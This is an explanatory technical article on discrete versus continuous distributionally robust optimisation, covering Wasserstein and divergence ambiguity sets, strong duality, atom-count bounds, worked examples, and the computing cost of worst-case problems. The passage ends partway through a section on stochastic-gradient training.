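# Discrete and continuous distributionally robust optimisation: computing cost, generalisation and worst-case sampling

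## What separates discrete from continuous distributionally robust optimisation?

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a method for making a decision, or fitting a model, when the probability distribution behind the data is uncertain. The user starts from a reference distribution, usually a record of past observations, surrounds it with a set of plausible alternatives, and looks for the choice that does best under the worst of them. Herbert Scarf worked out an early case in 1958, finding how much stock a newsvendor should order if he knows only the mean and variance of demand. Rahimian and Mehrotra's survey *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) traces the present name to a later paper by Delage and Ye.

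Medical classifiers show why people want such a method. In *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025), a team trained four standard image networks to detect metastases on tissue slides from four hospitals, then tested them on slides from a fifth hospital with a different protocol. The AUROC (the chance that a model ranks a random diseased sample above a random healthy one) fell by 7% on average, and the Brier score, a measure of error in predicted probabilities, rose by 22%. The AUROC of the breast-mass models in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* fell by 0.12 on average on images from outside sources. DRO is meant to prepare a model for such shifts during training, but the set of alternative distributions around the four hospitals' slides may not include the fifth hospital's.

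When the reference distribution is a finite sample, the worst-case distribution usually also consists of finitely many points. Three recent papers treat this as a defect and propose distributions with a smooth density instead: *Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* by Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), which introduced FlowDRO; *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space* by Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025); and *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Iterative Algorithms in Continuous Probability Spaces* by Zhu, Zhu and Xie (2026).

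### The two objectives

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the observed data points (a slide together with its diagnosis, say), each a vector of d numbers. Let θ stand for the parameters of the model and ℓ(θ, x) for its loss on the point x. The empirical distribution P puts weight 1/n on each observed point. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta,x_i)\;=\;\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,\ell(\theta,x).$$

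*Representation-Aware Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) gives two reasons why this can go wrong. With few data points the solution is unstable, and with any number of data points it may do badly once the deployment distribution moves away from the one that produced the sample. DRO replaces the single distribution P by an ambiguity set 𝓑 of distributions:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{B}}\ \mathbb{E}_{v\sim Q}\,\ell(\theta,v).$$

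We can think of the inner maximum as an adversary who sees θ and then picks the distribution Q in 𝓑 with the largest expected loss. This Q is the worst-case distribution, also called the least favourable distribution in the statistical literature. We write v for a point drawn from Q, to distinguish it from a reference point x.

DRO's behaviour depends on how large 𝓑 is. If 𝓑 contains only P, DRO reduces to ERM. If it contains every distribution on the possible data, the adversary puts all the weight on the single most damaging point, and the problem becomes classical robust optimisation, which is often considered too cautious. Early work, such as Scarf's, defined 𝓑 by moments. But very different distributions can share a mean and a variance, so moment sets include many implausible ones, as Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann explain in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024). Most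 current work instead uses a ball, which contains all distributions within some distance of P, and two notions of distance dominate.

### Reweighting the data or moving it

An f-divergence compares two distributions through their likelihood ratio. Take a convex function f with f(1) = 0. When Q puts no mass where P has none,

$$D_f(Q,P)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,f\!\left(\frac{dQ}{dP}(x)\right),$$

where dQ/dP(x) measures how many times likelier x is under Q than under P. Around an empirical distribution, with Q giving weight qᵢ to the point xᵢ, this becomes (1/n) Σ f(n qᵢ). The choice f(s) = s log s − s + 1 yields the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and f(s) = (s − 1)² yields the Pearson χ²-divergence.

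Both of these are infinite if the adversary puts any mass outside the sample, so she can give more weight to slides that the classifier gets wrong but cannot add new ones. Some other divergences, including total variation, can stay finite when new points are added, but Kuhn and colleagues note that most papers on total variation forbid new points with an extra constraint. This is a severe limitation for a hospital with a new staining protocol, because practically all of its images lie outside the sample. If the true distribution has a density, a Kullback–Leibler ball around the empirical distribution contains it with probability zero, as *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) points out. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) criticises the whole class of fast-growing f on similar grounds. Such balls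 still have statistical uses. The survey by Kuhn and colleagues cites a result that if the radius of a reversed Kullback–Leibler ball shrinks like 1/n, the worst-case loss asymptotically gives the least conservative confidence bound on the true expected loss.

The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability mass has to travel. Think of P and Q as two piles of sand. A coupling π is a plan for reshaping one into the other; formally, it is a joint distribution of pairs (x, v) in which x follows P and v follows Q. The distance is the cost of the cheapest plan, and the two common versions price a journey differently:

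$$W_1(Q,P)=\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\|v-x\|,\qquad W_2(Q,P)=\Big(\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\|v-x\|^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

Suppose P puts weight ½ on the number 0 and ½ on the number 4, and Q puts ½ on 1 and ½ on 5. Sending 0 to 1 and 4 to 5 moves every grain by one unit, an average of 1. The crossed plan, 0 to 5 and 4 to 1, averages 4. The cheaper plan counts, so W1 = 1. Two other choices of Q at the same W1 distance bring out the differences:

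| Q | W1 | W2 | Kullback–Leibler |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ on 1, ½ on 5 | 1 | 1 | infinite |
| ½ on 0, ½ on 6 | 1 | 1.41 | infinite |
| ¼ on 0, ¾ on 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.13 |

W2 is larger when a little mass moves a long way than when all the mass moves a short way. Kullback–Leibler divergence rules out both shifts, however small, and is only 0.13 for the reweighting. It would still be 0.13 if the two points were 4,000 units apart, because likelihood ratios don't depend on distance. A Wasserstein ball around a finite sample contains both discrete and continuous distributions, whereas a Kullback–Leibler ball around one contains only discrete distributions. The dispute over discreteness is therefore mostly about Wasserstein DRO.

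### A cap or a charge

There are two ways to hold the adversary back. The constrained form caps the distance at a radius δ:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{Q:\,W_2(Q,P)\le\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{v\sim Q}\,\ell(\theta,v).$$

The penalised form lets her go anywhere and bills her for the trip:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{Q}\ \Big\{\mathbb{E}_{v\sim Q}\,\ell(\theta,v)-\frac{1}{2\gamma}\,W_2(Q,P)^2\Big\}.$$

Xu and colleagues use a Lagrange multiplier, λ = 1/(2γ), to replace the limit on movement with a penalty. A larger γ lowers this penalty and so allows larger moves.

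With a linear loss, ℓ(θ, v) = θ·v, the adversary's best response under the penalty is to move each x to v = x + γθ, which shifts the whole distribution by γ‖θ‖. Under the cap, the distribution shifts in the same direction by δ. The two shifts are equal when δ = γ‖θ‖, so a fixed γ corresponds to a radius that changes as training changes θ. For other losses, the penalised maximum can be infinite while the capped maximum is finite. This happens when the loss is cv²/2 for a single number v and γ exceeds 1/c, because the loss then grows faster than the penalty as v moves away from x.

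The three papers that argue for the continuous approach all use the penalised form with γ (or an equivalent λ) fixed in advance, so their radius has to be measured afterwards. A fair comparison with a constrained method requires checking that the two adversaries had similar radii.

### Where "discrete" can enter

In this literature, a discrete distribution puts its mass on atoms, which are single points with positive probability, while a continuous one has a density. In much of optimisation, "discrete" instead means that decisions must be whole numbers, but here θ is always a vector of real numbers. Either label can describe the reference distribution, the worst-case distribution or the solver, and arguments go wrong when they confuse these uses.

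The reference distribution P is discrete when it is the empirical distribution, and continuous when the user assumes a density, such as that of the population the sample came from.

The worst case Q is often of the same type as P, discrete or continuous. Xu and colleagues remark that if P has no density then the worst case usually has none either, which is partly why they assume a density for P. But a P with a density can still produce a worst case without one. Suppose P has a density on the line and the loss is ℓ(v) = −|v|, which peaks at zero. The penalised adversary moves every point towards zero by a distance γ, and every point that started within γ of zero ends up exactly there, so the worst case has an atom at zero. Xu and colleagues rule out such cases in their optimality theorems by assuming a smooth loss and a worst case that has a density.

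The solver is discrete when it stores and updates a finite list of perturbed points v₁, …, vₙ, one for each sample point. This particle method can serve as a numerical approximation even when the theory assumes that P has a density. The alternative is to learn a transport map, a function that sends any x to its perturbed position. Cheng and colleagues state their theory for a reference distribution with a density, but acknowledge that the scheme it covers runs only on samples. They then train a neural network to reproduce the moved points and generalise to new ones. Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that training a map relies on empirical data. A theorem about a continuous reference therefore does not automatically apply to what the program computes, since the code may use only a finite sample.

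### The three charges

The three papers argue, in similar words, that discrete formulations scale poorly, generalise to a limited extent and need a lot of computation for worst-case inference. Their agreement is less independent than it looks, because Yao Xie of Georgia Tech is an author of all three and each paper proposes its own continuous method.

Xu and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both say that finding the discrete worst case means solving a linear program with on the order of n² variables, where n is the number of sample points, because the program needs a variable for the mass that moves between each pair of points. With 5,000 images, roughly the size of one digit class in Xu and colleagues' experiments, that makes 25 million variables. Both papers say that the computation needed to solve a linear program typically grows with the square of the number of variables, so by their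 estimate doubling the data multiplies the computation by sixteen. A hospital group facing a program of this size would have to train its robust classifier on a small subset of its slides. This objection is weaker if a user doesn't have to solve that particular program, and Xu and colleagues themselves derive a penalised version that splits into n separate searches, one for each data point.

The criticism about generalisation starts from hypothesis testing, where a detector decides which of two populations a sample came from. Xu and colleagues argue that if both worst-case distributions lie only on the training points, the optimal detector is defined only at those points and cannot classify a new patient whose measurements match none of them. They illustrate this in one dimension, with samples from two overlapping normal distributions and a W2 radius of 0.1. Smoothing the detector with a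 Gaussian kernel would fill the gaps, but they say the smoothed detector is no longer minimax optimal, meaning that it is no longer guaranteed to do best against the worst case.

In machine learning, "generalisation" also means how well a trained model performs on new data. A neural network with parameters θ returns an answer for every input, whatever distribution it trained against, so an undefined detector and a poorly performing classifier are separate failures that need separate evidence. The papers also differ on what the discrete worst case looks like. Both Xu and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues describe it as lying on the training points. Cheng and colleagues say this too, but they add that the adversarial samples are in effect confined to perturbations of training points, which are generally not training points themselves.

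Worst-case inference means producing the worst-case counterpart of a data point, or a fresh sample from the worst-case distribution, after θ is trained. Cheng and colleagues want this for stress tests in fields such as power systems and healthcare, where rare conditions cause most of the harm and seldom appear in the records. A hospital might want to see, for each new batch of slides, the nearby images most likely to mislead its classifier. Some standard reformulations of DRO give the worst-case loss without the distribution that produces it, which is enough for training θ but not for worst-case inference. Pointwise methods do return perturbed points, but only for the data they ran on. Cheng and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both say that such a method needs "retraining" for every unseen point. This "retraining" is a new search for v with θ held fixed, and each iteration takes a gradient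 through the classifier with respect to its input. A learned map would need only a single forward pass. Whether the saving matters depends on how many new points the user has, how long each search takes and how much computation it took to train the map.

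## Why do classical formulations produce a discrete worst case?

Finding the worst-case distribution in a Wasserstein ball around a sample of n points reduces to n separate searches, each for a single point, and the points found are usually the atoms of that distribution. The problem simplifies in this way even though the ball contains infinitely many distributions and checking whether a given one lies inside it can be hard. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) points out that computing the distance between a uniform distribution on a d-dimensional cube and a distribution with only two atoms is #P-hard, so no efficient algorithm for it is known.

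### From one search over distributions to n searches over points

Fix θ and let P be the empirical distribution on x₁, …, xₙ. The adversary wants the largest expected loss over all Q with W2(Q, P) ≤ δ. Any transport plan starts with mass 1/n at each xᵢ and sends it somewhere, perhaps to many places. Let Qᵢ be the distribution of those destinations. Then Q is the average of Q₁, …, Qₙ, and her problem becomes

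$$\max_{Q_1,\dots,Q_n}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{v\sim Q_i}\,\ell(\theta,v)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{v\sim Q_i}\|v-x_i\|^2\le\delta^2 .$$

The data points interact only through the shared budget δ². To remove that link, introduce a multiplier λ ≥ 0, which acts as a price per unit of squared distance. A plan that respects the budget leaves δ² minus its cost unspent, and this amount is never negative. Adding λ times the unspent amount to the objective therefore cannot lower it, so the expected loss of any allowed Q is at most

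$$\lambda\delta^2+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{v\sim Q_i}\big[\ell(\theta,v)-\lambda\|v-x_i\|^2\big].$$

Now let the adversary ignore the budget and simply pay the price. Her choice of Qᵢ no longer affects what she can do with the other points, so she can treat each one alone. The average of a function is never larger than its maximum, which means that she loses nothing by sending all the mass at xᵢ to a single v that maximises ℓ(θ, v) − λ‖v − xᵢ‖². This search for the best v, starting from one x, is called a proximal step. The resulting upper bound holds for every λ, including the λ that makes it smallest. Strong duality is the result that the smallest bound is exact:

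$$\max_{Q:\,W_2(Q,P)\le\delta}\mathbb{E}_{v\sim Q}\,\ell(\theta,v)\;=\;\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\delta^2+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sup_{v}\big[\ell(\theta,v)-\lambda\|v-x_i\|^2\big]\Big\}.$$

Strictly speaking, the left side is a supremum, because in some problems no single Q reaches it. With λ = 1/(2γ), the expression in square brackets is the penalised adversary's objective for one data point. Apart from ties, the capped adversary makes the same moves as a penalised adversary whose γ matches the best λ.

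There is usually no gap because of how the right side changes with λ. It is convex in λ, and its slope is δ² minus the average squared distance that the points move. If the points move too little to use up the budget, lowering λ lowers the bound, and if they move too far, raising λ lowers it. At the minimum, the average squared distance is exactly δ², so the two terms containing λ cancel and the bound equals the expected loss of a distribution that the adversary is allowed to choose. In *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, Gao and Kleywegt turn this idea into a proof by constructing distributions whose expected loss is arbitrarily close to the bound.

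Several groups proved versions of the result. The survey by Kuhn and colleagues credits Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2018), Zhao and Guan (2018), Blanchet and Murthy (2019) and Gao and Kleywegt (2023), among others, with extending distance-based DRO beyond data that can take only finitely many values. In *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn used W1 balls around an empirical distribution and assumed that the set of possible data is convex. Blanchet and Murthy's version allows other penalties for moving a data point. According to the tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues, the penalty only has to be non-negative, lower semicontinuous (a mild continuity condition) and zero exactly when v = x.

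Gao and Kleywegt allow Wasserstein distances of any order from 1 upwards and don't require the loss or the set of possible data to be convex. Their main conditions are that the loss has a finite average under P and is upper semicontinuous in v, which means it takes the higher value wherever it jumps. If the loss grows faster than squared distance, both sides of the equation are infinite for every positive radius. When δ = 0, equality can fail for such a loss because the left side is the ordinary average loss while the right side is still infinite.

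They also allow any reference distribution with a finite second moment. If P has a density, the average over n points becomes an integral over P, with one proximal step for each x. Xu and colleagues recover the same formula for a reference with a density using transport maps. The worst case is therefore discrete because an empirical P supplies only n starting points, not because of duality alone.

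### Why n + 1 atoms are enough

When each proximal step has a single solution, the worst case has n atoms of weight 1/n, some of which may coincide. If a step has tied solutions, the worst case can have one more atom. Suppose three readings of a river's height are −1, 0 and 2 metres relative to its usual level. A flood wall fails at 3 metres, so the loss at height v is 1 if v ≥ 3 and 0 otherwise. The W2 radius is 0.5, which gives the adversary a budget of 0.5² = 0.25.

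Raising the reading of 2 to 3 uses the least of her budget. Moving all of its mass would require ⅓ × 1² ≈ 0.33, which exceeds the budget, so she moves three quarters of it, leaving 1/12 of the total probability at 2 and putting ¼ at 3. The worst-case probability of failure is therefore ¼, and the worst-case distribution has four atoms, one more than the number of data points. In the dual problem the best λ is 1. The penalty for moving one metre then equals the gain of 1 from breaching the wall, so staying and moving are equally good, and the budget determines how much mass does each.

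No problem needs more than one such split. *On Linear Optimization over Wasserstein Balls* (Yue, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2020) proves this by counting constraints. The adversary's problem is a linear program whose variables are the amounts of mass sent from each xᵢ to each possible v. It has infinitely many variables but only n + 1 constraints. One constraint per data point fixes the mass leaving it at 1/n, and the last is the budget. As in an ordinary linear program, some optimal solution has no more positive variables than constraints. Each of the n data points needs at least one destination, and so at least one positive variable, which leaves at most one point with a second destination. This count applies when some optimal plan uses the whole budget. If every optimal plan leaves part of it unused, the adversary can put all the mass on a single point where the loss is largest.

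Earlier bounds on the number of atoms were slightly looser. Yue and colleagues credit Wozabal with the first bound, n + 3, and Owhadi and Scovel with the next, n + 2. Gao and Kleywegt were the first to prove the n + 1 bound in general, using the optimality conditions of the dual problem. The flood example shows that n atoms aren't always enough.

Splitting a data point between two destinations is unnecessary when the loss is concave in v, because replacing the destinations with their average cannot lower the loss or raise the transport cost. Wang, You and colleagues (2020), in *Second-order Conic Programming Approach for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Two-stage Linear Programs*, also found worst cases that move each sample without splitting it. They used W1 balls and studied planning problems in which some decisions are made before the uncertain data is known and others after.

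A program that can move only whole data points may underestimate the worst case. For the flood wall, it would give a failure probability of zero, because no reading can move the full distance within the budget. Gao and Kleywegt show that the error shrinks if the program replaces each of the n data points with K copies and moves the copies separately. When the budget binds and the loss grows at most linearly, apart from bounded jumps, the error is at most a constant divided by nK. Two copies of each river reading give a failure probability of 1/6, and four copies give the exact answer of 1/4.

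The n + 1 result guarantees that a discrete worst case exists if any worst case does, but continuous ones may exist too. Suppose P puts all its mass at 0, the data cannot be negative, the loss is v and the adversary has a W1 radius of δ. The expected loss and the distance from P then both equal the mean of Q, so every distribution with mean δ is a worst case. These include a single atom at δ and the exponential distribution with mean δ, which has a density. Continuous worst cases exist here because, at λ = 1, every v solves the proximal step. If each step has a unique solution at the best λ, every worst case must send all the mass at xᵢ to that solution and is therefore discrete.

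The discrete structure is useful in practice because it replaces an infinite-dimensional search with a finite one, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge even though they argue for continuous worst cases.

### When no worst case is attained

For a W2 ball of positive radius, Yue and colleagues show that the worst-case loss is finite if and only if the loss grows no faster than squared distance. In symbols, there must be a constant c and a point x₀ with

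$$\ell(\theta,v)\le c\,(1+\|v-x_0\|^2)\quad\text{for all }v.$$

If the same bound holds with an exponent below 2, some distribution attains the maximum. The maximum is also attained whenever the set of possible data is bounded. If the set is unbounded and the loss grows exactly as fast as squared distance, a worst-case distribution may or may not exist.

The same borderline case exists for W1, where the loss is compared with distance itself. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, and Gao and Kleywegt, give examples in which no worst-case distribution exists. Suppose P puts all its mass at 0, the W1 radius is 0.5 and the loss is max(0, v − 1). The adversary can move 10% of the mass to 5, for an expected loss of 0.4, or 1% of it to 50, for an expected loss of 0.49. Moving less mass further brings the expected loss arbitrarily close to 0.5, but it never reaches 0.5 because the first unit of distance adds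 no loss. These distributions approach P itself, whose expected loss is zero, so their limit is not a worst case either.

Gao and Kleywegt give an exact criterion for when a worst case exists, using the loss's growth rate κ, the limiting ratio of loss to squared distance (or to distance, for W1) as v goes to infinity. The penalty λ can't be lower than κ, or the proximal steps would be infinite. If the best λ is above κ, a worst case exists. If it equals κ, a worst case exists only under further conditions, chiefly that the solutions to the proximal steps can be combined to use the budget exactly. In the example above, κ and the best λ are both 1, and the only solution at that λ is to stay at 0, which uses none of the budget.

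A missing worst case need not prevent the training of θ, but it leaves worst-case inference with no distribution to sample from.

### A worked example with three data points

Return to the river readings −1, 0 and 2, again with a W2 radius of 0.5, but let the loss now be v². The ordinary average loss is (1 + 0 + 4)/3 ≈ 1.67. For a price λ > 1, the proximal step from x maximises v² − λ(v − x)². Setting the derivative to zero gives

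$$v=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda-1}\,x .$$

Every point is therefore multiplied by the same factor s, which the budget determines. The average squared move is (s − 1)² × 5/3, and setting this equal to 0.25 gives s ≈ 1.387. The three readings move to −1.39, 0 and 2.77, each with probability ⅓, and the average loss rises to 3.21. The corresponding Lagrange multiplier is λ = s/(s − 1) ≈ 3.58, so γ = 1/(2λ) ≈ 0.140.

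We can check this against the dual problem, which here is to minimise 0.25λ + (5/3)λ/(λ − 1). The value is 3.83 at λ = 2 and 3.33 at λ = 5. The minimum is 3.21, at λ ≈ 3.58, which equals the loss the adversary achieves. Because the loss function grows exactly as fast as squared distance, the simpler condition of Yue and colleagues can't tell us whether a worst case exists. Gao and Kleywegt's criterion shows that one does, because the optimal λ is well above κ = 1.

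The adversary divides her budget among the readings in proportion to their squares. If she used all of it on the largest reading, she could move it from 2 to about 2.87, but the average loss would reach only 3.07. She leaves the reading at 0 unchanged because, at this penalty rate, any move would add more to the penalty than to the loss.

Two of the three atoms are no longer at data points, which is the usual outcome when v can take any value. The claim that the worst case lies on the training points fits a different formulation, in which the data can take only finitely many values. Gao and Kleywegt write the worst case for that formulation as a linear program with a variable for each pair of values. If the permitted values are the sample points themselves, the program has on the order of n² variables, as in the complaint about scaling, and the worst case has to stay on the sample. The restriction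 also makes the adversary much weaker. If the river can only be at −1, 0 or 2, the same radius raises the average loss from 1.67 to just 1.92, compared with 3.21 when she can move the readings freely.

### The same adversary with a normal reference

If a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 5/3 replaces the three readings, the proximal step from a given x is unchanged, because it depends only on x, the loss and λ. The dual problem is also unchanged, because it depends on the reference distribution only through the average of x², which is still 5/3. The adversary therefore chooses the same λ and multiplies every x by 1.387. A normal variable multiplied by a constant is still normal, so the worst case is a normal distribution with variance 1.387² × 5/3 ≈ 3.21.

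The tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues gives an exact formula for the W2 distance between normal distributions. In one dimension, with equal means, the distance is the difference between the standard deviations. Here the standard deviations are 1.291 and 1.791, so the distance is 0.5 and the worst case lies exactly on the edge of the ball.

The discrete and continuous problems have the same γ, the same transport map and the same worst-case loss. The worst case has three atoms in the discrete problem and a density in the continuous one because the reference distributions do. A worst case can lack a density even when its reference has one, as the earlier example with the loss −|v| showed, but this map stretches the line without collapsing any part of it to a point.

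### Reweighting

An adversary that can only reweight the data also produces a discrete worst case, for the more direct reason that the atoms are fixed in advance at the sample points. Rahimian and Mehrotra observe that when the data can take only finitely many values, the adversary's choice reduces to a vector of probabilities. With n distinct sample points, it chooses weights q₁, …, qₙ to maximise Σ qᵢ ℓ(θ, xᵢ).

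A common example is conditional value-at-risk, the average loss over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. With the loss v², the readings −1, 0 and 2 have losses of 1, 0 and 4, so the average over the worst two thirds is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. This is also the worst-case expected loss in a DRO problem where the adversary can raise each weight to at most 1.5 times its original value of ⅓. She puts ½ on −1, ½ on 2 and nothing on 0, which again gives 2.5. In their survey, Kuhn and colleagues credit Artzner and colleagues and Delbaen with the general result that every risk measure satisfying certain consistency axioms is a worst-case expectation over some set of distributions.

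We can't tell from the figures 2.5 and 3.21 which adversary is stronger, because the sizes of their ambiguity sets are not comparable. The difference is clearer in the flood wall example. A reweighting adversary cannot put any probability above 2 metres, however much it is allowed to change the weights, so it assigns zero probability to the river reaching 3 metres. The Wasserstein adversary assigned that a probability of ¼.

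A divergence based on reweighting can also rank the wrong distribution as closer. Gao and Kleywegt compare the brightness histograms of three versions of an image: an observed version with reduced contrast, the true image, and one too dark to show much detail. The dark image is closer to the observed one in Kullback–Leibler divergence (2.33) than the true image is (5.05), so any Kullback–Leibler ball around the observed histogram that includes the true one must also include the dark one. The order reverses under W1, where the true image is at 30.7 and the dark one at 84.0.

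Some f-divergences let the adversary create new atoms but don't limit how far these can be from the sample. In an example from the survey by Kuhn and colleagues, she can move a fixed share of the probability to any point outside the sample. With the loss v² and no bound on the river's height, the worst-case loss would be infinite.

Reweighting, like transport, gives a worst case with a density if the reference has one. If the reference is again the normal distribution with variance 5/3, and the adversary can multiply its density by at most 1.5, she removes the probability between about −0.56 and 0.56 and multiplies the density by 1.5 everywhere else. The average loss is then 2.45. Her worst case now puts some probability above 3 metres, but only because the normal reference already did.

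## How does the computing cost grow with the amount of data?

The complaint about scaling concerns a linear program with roughly n² variables. This program comes from robust hypothesis testing, where the adversary controls two distributions at once, and is rarely needed to train one model against one Wasserstein ball. Depending on the loss, the user can instead solve a convex program whose size is proportional to n, or update θ using small random batches, each requiring an amount of computation that doesn't depend on n.

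### The program with n² variables

*Robust Hypothesis Testing Using Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2018) develops a robust detector and tests it on phone accelerometer readings, where it has to detect when the owner changes activity, for instance from jogging to walking. Given n₁ readings of one kind and n₂ of the other, the method puts a W1 ball around each empirical distribution. The adversary picks one distribution from each ball, Q₁ and Q₂, to make the two as hard to tell apart as possible.

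*Robust Hypothesis Testing with Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets* (Xie, Gao and Xie, 2021) measures that difficulty as the sum of the detector's two error probabilities. For discrete distributions and the best possible detector, this sum equals the overlap Σ min{Q₁(v), Q₂(v)}. Only points where both distributions have mass contribute, so the adversary has to move mass from the two samples to the same points.

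Suppose one sample is a single point at 0, the other is a single point at 4, and each W1 radius is 1. The adversary can move half of each sample to the midpoint, 2. Or she can send a quarter of each sample across to the other's position. Both plans use up her budgets, and both give an overlap of ½. Gao and colleagues use the triangle inequality to prove that she never needs the midpoint: some worst-case pair always lies on the n₁ + n₂ training points. The unknowns are then the amounts of mass sent from each training point to every other, and their number is

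$$n_1(n_1+n_2)+n_2(n_1+n_2)=(n_1+n_2)^2 .$$

Xie and colleagues give a small example with one reading at −2 for the first population, readings at 1 and 3 for the second, and radii of 1. The problem has nine variables. In the solution, the adversary moves 28% of the first distribution to 1 and 3% to 3, and moves 29% of the second to −2. The overlap rises from 0 to 0.60, so even the best detector has error probabilities that add up to 0.60.

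Xu and colleagues mention 5,000 handwritten digits per class. With that many points, the program has 25 million variables and would need about 6 × 10¹⁴ operations under their quadratic rule, ignoring constant factors. But the test needs both classes, which makes 10,000 points and 100 million variables, so the same rule gives 10¹⁶ operations.

These estimates assume a general-purpose solver, and Gao and colleagues were more optimistic about their own program. Once the solver has the distances between all pairs of points, the dimension d no longer affects the cost, so images are no harder than three-dimensional accelerometer readings. For three of the four error measures they consider, they give a complexity of order ln n₁ + ln n₂. This appears to count the iterations of a first-order method, each of which must process all (n₁ + n₂)² variables. Ten thousand iterations on 100 million variables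 would take around 10¹² operations, ten thousand times fewer than 10¹⁶.

The proof also covers only W1, not W2, because it needs the triangle inequality, which holds for distances but not for squared distances. Suppose the samples are again at 0 and 4, now with W2 radii of 1. The squared distance from each sample to the midpoint is 4, so the adversary can move a quarter of each sample there, for an overlap of ¼. The squared distance between the samples is 16, so the adversary can exchange only a sixteenth of each, for an overlap of ⅛. A program that allows only training points as destinations would therefore give half of the true worst-case error. The theorem does not cover Xu and colleagues' one-dimensional illustration, which combines a W2 radius with a worst case on the training points.

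### Why one ball is easier than two

Gao and colleagues distinguish their problem from ordinary DRO. In the hypothesis test, the value of moving mass to a point v depends on how much of the other distribution is already there, which links all the moves together. In ordinary DRO with θ fixed, the value of moving mass to v is ℓ(θ, v), whatever happens to the rest of the data, and only the shared budget links the moves. As the previous section showed, the multiplier λ removes that link and leaves n separate searches.

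The link in the hypothesis test arises because Gao and colleagues optimise over every possible detector. For the same kind of test, Zhu and colleagues use a detector with parameters θ, such as a neural network. When θ is fixed, the detector assigns a definite loss to every point, so the overlap disappears from the objective and the adversary's problem splits into n₁ + n₂ searches. Even robust hypothesis testing therefore needs the large program only if the user wants the best detector of any form.

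The searches together have nd unknowns instead of n². For n = 5,000 digit images of d = 784 pixels, that is 3.9 million unknowns, split into 5,000 independent searches that a computer can run in parallel. Doubling the data doubles the number of searches but doesn't change the size of each one. The difficulty of each search depends on the loss.

### Losses with a few straight pieces

Some losses make the searches unnecessary. Suppose the loss is piecewise affine, meaning that it is the largest of K straight-line functions of the data,

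$$\ell(\theta,v)=\max_{k\le K}\,(a_k\cdot v+b_k),$$

where the slopes and intercepts may depend on θ. Under W1 the adversary pays λ‖v − x‖ for each move. Along piece k the loss rises by at most ‖aₖ‖ per unit of distance. If λ is at least as large as the steepest slope, she gains nothing by moving. If λ is smaller, and the data can take any value, she gains without limit by moving ever further. The best λ is therefore the steepest slope itself, and the worst-case loss is

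$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(\theta,x_i)+\delta\,\max_{k}\|a_k\| .$$

A support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, fits this pattern. Its loss is max(0, 1 − y θ·x), where the label y is 1 or −1. If the adversary can move x but not y, the worst-case loss is the ordinary average plus δ‖θ‖, a penalty on the size of θ. Practitioners already add such a penalty to discourage overfitting, so the robust problem takes about as much computation as ordinary regularised training. The survey by Kuhn and colleagues treats this connection with regularisation as one of the field's main recent findings.

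Squared error has an equally simple formula under W2. For a linear regression in which only x can move, the worst-case loss is (√M + δ‖θ‖)², where M is the ordinary mean squared error. For the river readings in the previous section, the loss was v², the average loss M was 5/3 and the radius δ was 0.5. The formula gives (1.291 + 0.5)² ≈ 3.21, which matches the earlier result, and computing it takes only one pass over the data.

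If the data have known limits, such as pixel values between 0 and 1, the adversary can't move indefinitely, and a λ below the steepest slope becomes possible. Write the limits as m linear inequalities, Cv ≤ h. Applying linear-programming duality to each piece at each data point turns the problem into

$$\min_{\theta,\lambda,s,\mu}\ \lambda\delta+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad
\begin{cases}
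a_k\cdot x_i+b_k+\mu_{ik}\cdot(h-Cx_i)\le s_i\\
\|a_k-C^{\top}\mu_{ik}\|\le\lambda,\quad \mu_{ik}\ge0
\end{cases}\ \text{for all } i,k .$$

This program is convex when the slopes and intercepts are affine in θ. It has one vector μᵢₖ, with m entries, for each data point and each piece, so its size is proportional to nKm. With two pieces and upper and lower limits on all 784 pixels, 5,000 images need about 16 million variables, not far below the 25 million (n²) in the complaint. The gap widens with more data because the program's size grows only linearly with n. With 50,000 images, it has about 157 million variables, while n² is 2.5 billion.

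Most models do not have such a convenient loss. *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) notes that Wasserstein DRO becomes computationally hard outside certain combinations of loss and transport cost. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *DRO*, a paper on a Python library of the same name, that only heuristic or approximate algorithms exist for neural networks and tree ensembles.

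### One proximal step for each sampled point

For neural networks, the usual approach is to train by stochastic gradients on the penalised problem, which by duality is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,\max_v\Big\{\ell(\theta,v)-\frac1{2\gamma}\|v-x\|^2\Big\}.$$

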